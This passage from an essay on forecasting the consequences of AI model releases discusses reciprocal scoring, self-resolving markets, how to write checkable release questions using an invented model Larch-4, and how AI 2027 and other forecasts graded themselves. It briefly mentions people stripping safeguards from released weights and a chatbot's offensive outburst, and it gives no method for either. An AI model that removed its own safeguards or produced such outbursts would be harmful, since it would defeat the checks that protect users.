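All this depends on skill in the game carrying over to the real world, which Tetlock calls a "leap of faith". Lee and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Across 30 AI models, the ranking on the game's yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with the ranking on a test of real-world forecasting, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For questions 30 turns ahead, it was 0.63. But these correlations come from plain forecasts by AI models, so they don't show that people who predict the effects of interventions well in a game can do so elsewhere. More capable models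 also tended to score better in the game, so part of the agreement may reflect general ability.

Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow them, and Lee and colleagues warn that forecasting skill in the game may not transfer to a world with adaptive, human-like adversaries. Fraudsters, for example, change their methods when banks add checks. A more direct test would be to ask the same people to forecast the results of randomized trials like Active Site's. If the people who best forecast the effects of the game's interventions also did best on the trials, their forecasts about releases would deserve more trust.

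### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to look carefully for the right answer do best by doing the same.

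The same reward could also encourage people to agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so they could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too to match her. The method therefore relies on recruiting people whom the others trust to make an effort.

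Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because someone on the other team will then probably find it. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the paper recommends keeping team membership anonymous.

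### A test with known answers

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In one, $100 prizes went to the five people with the best ordinary scores, and in another to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on ordinary accuracy.

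The table gives the median standardised error in each group, where lower is better. The first measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second uses all five points of the range they gave.

| Group | People | Middle estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
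| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The groups given reciprocal and ordinary scoring both did significantly better than the control group on both measures. On the main measure, their results were almost the same, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). On the second measure, ordinary scoring did better (p = 0.03), and reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by about two-thirds as much.

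This supports the claim that people work as carefully when they expect their answers to be compared with experts' answers as when they expect them to be compared with the facts. But the superforecasters, who presumably formed the panel, were competing to predict the facts. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when two teams can only try to match each other's answers, as they would on a question that can never be resolved.

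### Covid-19 policies

The second study did test this. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues put two dozen experienced forecasters into two teams for two weeks. The forecasters predicted US Covid-19 deaths, first as things stood and then on the assumption that the government immediately adopted one of 11 policies or one of two combinations. Assuming immediate adoption helped separate a policy's effect from the conditions that lead to it, since governments tend to impose mask mandates when they expect many deaths.

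The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Forecasters expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000.

The forecasts of deaths without a new policy are the easiest to compare with what happened, and they were too low. The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when the US reported just under 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when it had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. An error like this can affect the estimated benefit of a policy. The forecasters expected a mask mandate to prevent about 30,000 deaths in 2020, or 11% of their total. If a mandate prevents a fixed share of deaths, 11% of the reported total would be about 41,000. The forecasts could still rank the policies correctly.

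Later research agreed with parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but it gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the version the forecasters ranked was stricter than most real orders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that even a perfect match with published research would not be very impressive, since forecasters could have copied the results of the best-known study.

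Some forecasters may also have adjusted their answers to the scoring. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%.

### Using the method for a release

Two teams could estimate how many frauds criminals would commit in the year after a developer published a model's weights, and how many they would commit if it did not. The organisers could score both answers whatever the developer decided, so forecasters would have no reason to understate the risk to get the model released and their forecasts scored. Someone who cared more about the decision than about the prize could still be tempted to understate it.

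The wording of the comparison affects the estimate. In the Covid-19 study, Karger and colleagues subtracted the forecast with a policy from the forecast as things stood, but they note that the second forecast may include some chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. Suppose that criminals would commit 1,000 frauds without a release and 1,200 with it, and that the forecasters think the developer is 60% likely to publish. Their forecast as things stand would be 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,120. Subtracting it from 1,200 gives an effect of 80 frauds, when the true effect is 200. The organisers should therefore ask explicitly about a world in which the developer does not publish.

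The resulting number would be more useful than a vague warning because people would have had a reason to research it. It would still be an estimate of what careful forecasters believe, with no evidence from the release itself. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which recommends the method for threats to humanity's survival, argues that even modest improvements in such judgments would be very valuable because so many lives are at stake.

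### When a group shares an error

Agreement between teams shows that they reasoned alike, but they may have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models went on to achieve on three tests. Specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and also underestimated the models.

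Someone who believed 50% on the second test and said so would have had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.86 for someone who said 7.2%. If the organisers had instead used reciprocal scoring against a team with a median of 7.2%, the person who said 50% would have had the worse score despite making the better forecast, with a squared error of 0.18 compared with zero for the person who said 7.2%.

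To address this, organisers could include people who disagree strongly and add related questions that will have answers. A team that does badly on those questions would be a poor judge of the unanswerable ones, even if another team agrees with it. Organisers can't fix the problem by assuming that forecasters always underestimate AI, because most of them overestimated it in Active Site's trial.

### Markets that settle themselves

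*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a related method in which people forecast one after another and can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so a 2% probability would give 50 forecasts on average. The last person's forecast then takes the place of the outcome, on the reasoning that this person has seen the most information. The last few people receive a flat fee, because the method can't give people so close to the end a good reason to be honest.

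Everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast just before theirs. If the previous forecast is p, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is proportional to

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose someone raises the forecast that a release will lead to a major fraud from 10% to 20%. If the final forecast is 30%, the formula gives about 0.13. If the final forecast is 10%, it gives about −0.04, so the person loses money. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, which makes lazy agreement less attractive than under reciprocal scoring.

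Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, don't mind financial risk, and start with the same beliefs about how likely the event is and what each piece of evidence would show. It also assumes that their private information is independent given the true answer, and that there are enough informed participants.

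These assumptions are a poor fit for arguments about releases. Critics and developers often start from very different beliefs, and many of them rely on the same system cards and news reports. If a system card understates what a model can do, later participants may repeat the error instead of correcting it, and scoring against the final forecast would reward them for doing so. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that experiments with methods that pay people without checking the outcome have been limited, with mixed results.

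## How to write a release forecast that can be checked

Scoring forecasters against one another makes sense for questions that will never have an answer. Many questions about a release will have one, provided someone writes them down beforehand and settles how to judge them. Suppose an invented company, Larch, has trained a language model called Larch-4 and will decide by the end of March 2027 whether to publish its weights. A critic warns that publishing them could start a wave of AI fraud. In February, the critic and Larch agree to replace the warning with a question:

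"If Larch publishes the weights of Larch-4 by 31 March 2027, will the AI Incident Database list at least 60 frauds that began between 1 April and 30 September 2027 and in which the offender used an AI model?"

### The parts of the question

The critic and Larch also have to agree on some rules that don't fit into the question itself. The table lists all the parts.

| Part | For Larch-4 | What can go wrong without it |
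|---|---|---|
| Model and form of release | Larch-4, as weights that anyone can download | People count a hosted version or a later model |
| Observable outcome | Frauds in which the offender used an AI model | Both sides claim to have been right about "a wave" |
| Threshold | At least 60 | One fraud could count as proof, or a thousand could fall short |
| Deadline | Frauds that began by 30 September 2027 | The critic can always reply that the wave is still coming |
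| Data source | The AI Incident Database | Each side picks the record that suits it |
| Condition with its own test | Anyone can download the weights from Larch's page without approval by 31 March | Nobody can tell whether the forecast applies |
| Comparison | The same question for the case in which Larch withholds the weights | The forecast covers all AI fraud, not what the release adds |
| Probability | The critic answers 65% | Nobody can calculate a score |
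| Resolver | An outside judge whom both sides accept | An interested party grades the forecast |
| Rule for late reports | Count cases that enter the database by 31 March 2028 | Slow reporting makes the release look harmless |
| Rule for voiding | Void the question if the weights leak or the database closes | The sides argue over an event nobody planned for |

The condition needs its own test because releases don't always go as planned. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 after a few hours, and Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before the planned release. Larch's question should count a release even if the company later withdraws the weights, because copies would remain. If the weights leak before Larch decides, the resolver should void the question, because Larch will have neither published them nor kept them private.

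A threshold can be ambiguous even when it is a number. *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions written by users, resolves as "yes" if the best open-weight model scores at most 7% less than the best model overall on a test of graduate-level science. This could mean 7 percentage points or 7% of the leader's score. An example given with the question counts scores of 59.4 and 51.1 as a gap of 8.3%, so the threshold is in percentage points. As a share of the leader's score, the gap would be 14%. Under the question's rules, a gap of exactly 7% counts as "yes".

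A looser threshold leaves more to the resolver's judgment. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* requires an open-weight model to beat Anthropic's model on at least one major benchmark category, and gives only examples of the benchmarks that count. Someone who wants a "yes" can keep looking for a favourable test. If there were 20 suitable tests and an open model had an independent 10% chance of leading on each, it would have about an 88% chance of leading on at least one.

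The data source has to be visible to outsiders. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay describing the years up to 2026, in which AI propaganda became far more common. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked him how it had turned out. Kokotajlo thought he had basically been wrong, but also that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. The people running the bot farms would know, and Collier added that the platforms probably have data too. If Kokotajlo had tried to choose a public data source in 2021, he might have seen that the propaganda forecast would be very hard to settle. He also called his predictions about chip factories "insufficiently quantitative to really judge".

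### Six questions about one release

One question about fraud covers only a small part of the release's effects, so the critic and Larch write five more. All the thresholds are invented.

| Subject | Question | How the resolver settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will Larch-4 complete at least 40 of 100 fixed hacking tasks, without web access, by 31 May 2027? | An independent laboratory runs the tasks |
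| Spread | Will Hugging Face list at least 1,000 modified versions of Larch-4 on 31 December 2027? | The site's public listing |
| Misuse | Will the AI Incident Database list at least 60 AI-assisted frauds that began between April and September 2027? | The database as it stands on 31 March 2028 |
| Benefit | Will software maintainers confirm and fix at least 25 security flaws that people found with Larch-4 by 31 December 2027? | Public security notices that name the model |
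| Comparable model | Will another developer publish weights that score at least as high as Larch-4 on a named index by 30 September 2027? | The index's published scores |
| Safeguards | Within 30 days of publication, will someone publish a version that refuses under 10% of a fixed set of harmful requests and keeps 95% of Larch-4's score on a general test? | The same laboratory tests the public versions |

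The safeguards question includes a test of general ability because a crude modification could stop the refusals by damaging the model, which would also make it less dangerous.

Forecasters can base their answers about the comparable model on past delays, but they have to know which kind of delay they are using. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes two. The forward-looking delay is how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed model, while the backward-looking delay is how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open model. Larch's question is about the forward-looking delay, but researchers can only measure the backward-looking one today.

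Recent measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models are shorter than the six months to a year and a half that the US government heard in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested hacking skills and found gaps of four and five months for two open-weight models. Its 2025 evaluations had found gaps of 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that these results don't predict how later open-weight models will compare. If Larch-4 matches the best closed models and the four-month average holds, an equivalent open model should appear around July, well before the September deadline. The question has to exclude models built from Larch-4's own weights, because Larch's decision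 would have made those models possible.

People can also forecast the delay directly. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* gives a 50% chance that the gap in 2027 will exceed six months and a 26% chance that it will exceed a year. Trading volume is very low, so these probabilities are weak evidence. The format is still useful because a set of probabilities for different delays is more informative than a single probability for September.

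### Asking about misuse twice

To learn what publishing the weights would add, the critic and Larch ask the misuse question again, replacing its first words with "If Larch does not publish the weights of Larch-4 by 31 March 2027". Both versions count frauds committed with any AI model. If they counted only frauds committed with Larch-4, the answer for the withheld model would be "no" almost by definition, and the comparison would ignore criminals who use another model instead.

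Counting every AI-assisted fraud also makes the release's effect hard to see. If criminals using other models commit 50 of the recorded frauds and Larch-4 adds five, the total of 55 is still below the threshold. The resolver could record which cases involved Larch-4, but many victims and police forces would not know whether it was used.

A critic and a supporter of the release then answer all six questions. Larch publishes the weights on 15 March 2027. In October, Hugging Face changes how it groups modified versions, so the resolver voids the spread question. The table gives their Brier scores for the other five questions.

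| Question | Critic | Supporter | Result | Critic's score | Supporter's score | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 60% | Yes (46 tasks) | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| Spread | 70% | 85% | Void | – | – | – |
| Misuse, if Larch publishes | 65% | 20% | No (52 frauds) | 0.4225 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| Misuse, if Larch withholds | 30% | 15% | Condition not met | – | – | – |
| Benefit | 20% | 70% | No (11 flaws) | 0.0400 | 0.4900 | 0.2500 |
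| Comparable model | 40% | 85% | Yes (August) | 0.3600 | 0.0225 | 0.2500 |
| Safeguards | 95% | 70% | Yes (ninth day) | 0.0025 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| Average of the five scored | | | | 0.1730 | 0.1605 | 0.2500 |

Both forecasters did better than someone who always says 50%. The supporter's average score was slightly better, but the critic did better on three of the five questions. Each made one bad mistake, the critic about fraud and the supporter about benefits.

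Eight more frauds would have reversed the order. If the database had listed 60 instead of 52, the critic's average would have been 0.113 and the supporter's 0.2805, which is worse than always saying 50%. Forecasters can make scores less sensitive to such small differences by giving a probability for each of several thresholds, such as 40, 60 and 80 frauds. They would then get partial credit for being close, without anyone having to decide afterwards what "close" means.

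The critic's two misuse forecasts imply that publishing the weights raises the chance of 60 recorded frauds by 35 percentage points, while the supporter's imply a rise of 5 points. This was their main disagreement, and the scores don't settle it because the resolver could score only the forecasts for the decision Larch made. If Larch had withheld the weights and the database had still listed 52 frauds, the critic would have scored 0.09 and the supporter 0.0225 on the second version, and the resolver could not have scored their 65% and 20% forecasts for publication. The spread, benefit and safeguards questions would also have lapsed, but the resolver could still have answered the other two with Larch's help.

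A forecaster's record on the scored questions is still relevant to their estimate of what would have happened without the release. The critic understood the model and its safeguards well but underestimated how fast competitors would catch up. That error would tend to make the critic overestimate the release's effect, since criminals would soon have had an equivalent model anyway.

### What forecasting platforms ask now

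Forecasting websites already host questions about open models, but mostly about the models themselves. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had a 2027 deadline and resolved as "yes". Before OpenAI published its open-weight models in 2025, Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI’s open-weight model?* covered their size, licence and test scores. Forecasters could use such questions to test a condition or measure a capability, but the questions don't cover what people did with the models after release.

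Metaculus has also had to annul questions of this kind. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered several years. The answer was "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the part about 2026. It also annulled its own question, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which depended on an official finding that a developer had used a certain amount of computing power. The 31 forecasters had put the chance at 90%, and none received a score.

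Commentators tend to be less precise. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the US will slowly regain ground in "adoption metrics" of open models from early 2027. The prediction has a starting date and a direction, but a supporter could later choose whether to measure adoption by downloads, modified versions or paid use.

Writing good questions takes work, and researchers have started to automate it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts and had them draft questions with precise rules. Other agents rated whether each draft was worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically, and the researchers kept only drafts with the highest rating on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073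 drafts remained, or about one in nine.

A human forecaster then settled 100 of these by hand and found that three should be void. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named sources didn't publish the required figures for the other two. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need voiding, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The reviewers they hired to judge the wording were stricter and rejected about 8% of a sample as flawed.

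Almost all of these questions had deadlines within three months and concerned subjects such as regulation, markets and wars, which usually have good official records. Misuse of a downloaded model is much harder, because agents can write a precise question about it but can't supply the missing records needed to answer it. Automated drafting is more likely to help with questions about capability, safeguards and comparable models, which a test or a public listing can answer.

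### What happens when forecasters grade themselves

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with predictions and grades them the following year. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half. For the 2025 predictions, counting these as half raises the rate from 20% to 45%, because five of the ten were partly right.

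These percentages don't measure skill the way a Brier score does, because the predictions carry no probabilities. The report notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. The forecasters also grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording. Their misses were more often about timing than direction, which fits Clark's verdict on the GPT-2 warnings.

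*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop through 2027. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), one of the story's authors says they faced a trade-off between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and detailed ones, which give people specific hypotheses to examine even if any particular one is unlikely.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group had also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

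The 65% depends on how the group combined its predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less central. That is reasonable, but the group chose the method after the results were known. A later re-evaluation, which dropped some of the older predictions, put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

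The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Anyone scoring the published forecast has to use 0.66. Fixing a mistake in a model is good practice, but it produces a new forecast, and the original should keep its score.

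The wording also caused disputes. The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as some chatbots' outbursts in 2023 and 2024, unless a user deliberately provoked them. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of user prompts and partly on its own, and the group was unsure whether this counted. A reader also objected that the scenario never defined how often "frequently updated" models would change.

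A group that publishes its errors and its calculations deserves more trust than one that only announces its successes. But *AI 2027* predicted a pace of progress without giving probabilities, so the grading can't show whether the group was overconfident. When the forecast is about a release, the forecaster may have money at stake, so it is much more important that an outsider judges the outcome.

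### What developers predict and monitor

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out guidelines for open-weight developers that require a lot of testing but little prediction. The Chinese AI company Z.AI developed them with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. Before publishing weights, a developer should simulate attacks that remove the safeguards, and estimate the model's marginal risk by comparing it with existing tools and closed models. The developer should then place the model in a green zone, which allows publication, a yellow zone, which calls for a restricted or staged release, or a red zone, which means suspending the release.

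None of these steps requires a dated probability. The framework recommends setting risk thresholds by "holistic judgment", weighing society's capacity to cope against who might misuse the model, what it can do and where people will use it. This is sensible for a decision with many unknowns, but an outsider couldn't check whether a developer put a model in the right zone. A developer could make its judgment checkable by stating what it expects to see if a green rating is correct, such as fewer than 60 recorded frauds by a given date.

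Developers can't see how people use downloaded weights, so Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, modified versions that people host publicly, and shared systems for reporting incidents. These signals can reveal kinds of misuse but not how much occurs, so they are better for answering questions such as whether a version without safeguards will appear than for counting frauds.

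Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the people or groups they are worried about before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. The description would cover technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would help clarify questions about capability, because "someone can use Larch-4 to break into a bank" means something different if "someone" is a student with a laptop than if it is a state agency.

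Many developers don't yet do even the testing that such plans assume. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluating such models, and most met none.

Scorable forecasts from developers about the consequences of a particular release are hard to find. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 and its hopes for its 2025 open-weight models don't qualify, though a less prominent developer may have done better. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, but this concerns capability, not the effects of releasing a model. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction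 at all, sets out a more precise version that could prove false, and gives that version a probability of about 6%. He also wishes Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, so that people could have checked its reasoning earlier.

### Objections to writing forecasts this way

Critics can reasonably worry that measurable outcomes will draw attention away from important ones. Larch's questions cover recorded frauds and repaired flaws, but not whether people lose trust in what they read. If regulators judged developers by their scores, companies would have a reason to concentrate on whatever the questions measured. Critics could publish their unmeasured concerns alongside the questions and explain how each question relates to them, but the problem would remain because numbers are easier to cite than explanations. The problem is a strong reason not to let scores decide releases, but a much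 weaker reason not to score forecasts at all, since vague forecasts let forecasters claim credit whatever happens.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes would still go unscored in practice, since telling a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5% could take centuries. Forecasters can still predict the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. If an epidemic by a particular route requires someone to publish a version of Larch-4 without safeguards, a forecaster who gives that step a 2% chance can't consistently give an epidemic by that route more than 2%. If the step happens on the ninth day, as in the example, the forecaster has lost the main reason for thinking the epidemic unlikely. But someone who predicts the early steps well may be wrong about the last one, which nobody will have observed.

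Developers could also game the questions. Larch could use its private test results to propose only questions to which it already knows the answers. Five correct answers at 99% would give an average score of 0.0001, far better than the 0.1605 that the supporter earned on harder questions. Larch could also publish the weights on 1 April, a day after the deadline, so that every forecast that depended on publication would lapse. Having outsiders write the questions would help with the first problem, as would comparing forecasters only on questions that both have answered. With a later deadline, a company would have to delay publication longer to make the forecasts lapse, and a public count of lapsed forecasts would show how often each company did so. None of these measures would stop a developer from declining to take part, which is probably the easiest way to avoid a bad score.

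Resolving forecasts costs money, though less than a laboratory trial. The person who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes each, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. Instead, three AI agents settled them, and a fourth helped with the 131 questions on which they disagreed. The estimated error rate was about 5%. A person could check those 131 questions in about 28 hours but would miss any errors on which all three agents agreed.

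Larch's questions would each cost more to resolve, because a laboratory has to run the hacking tasks and test the modified versions, and someone has to read the fraud reports. The spread and comparable-model questions would take only minutes. Larch could pay the money into a fund that an outside body manages, so that the company doesn't choose who resolves the questions. The cost would be small for a company that can train a leading model. A small developer or a university group might struggle to pay it, but its model would usually be less dangerous, so it could reasonably answer only the questions that a public listing settles.
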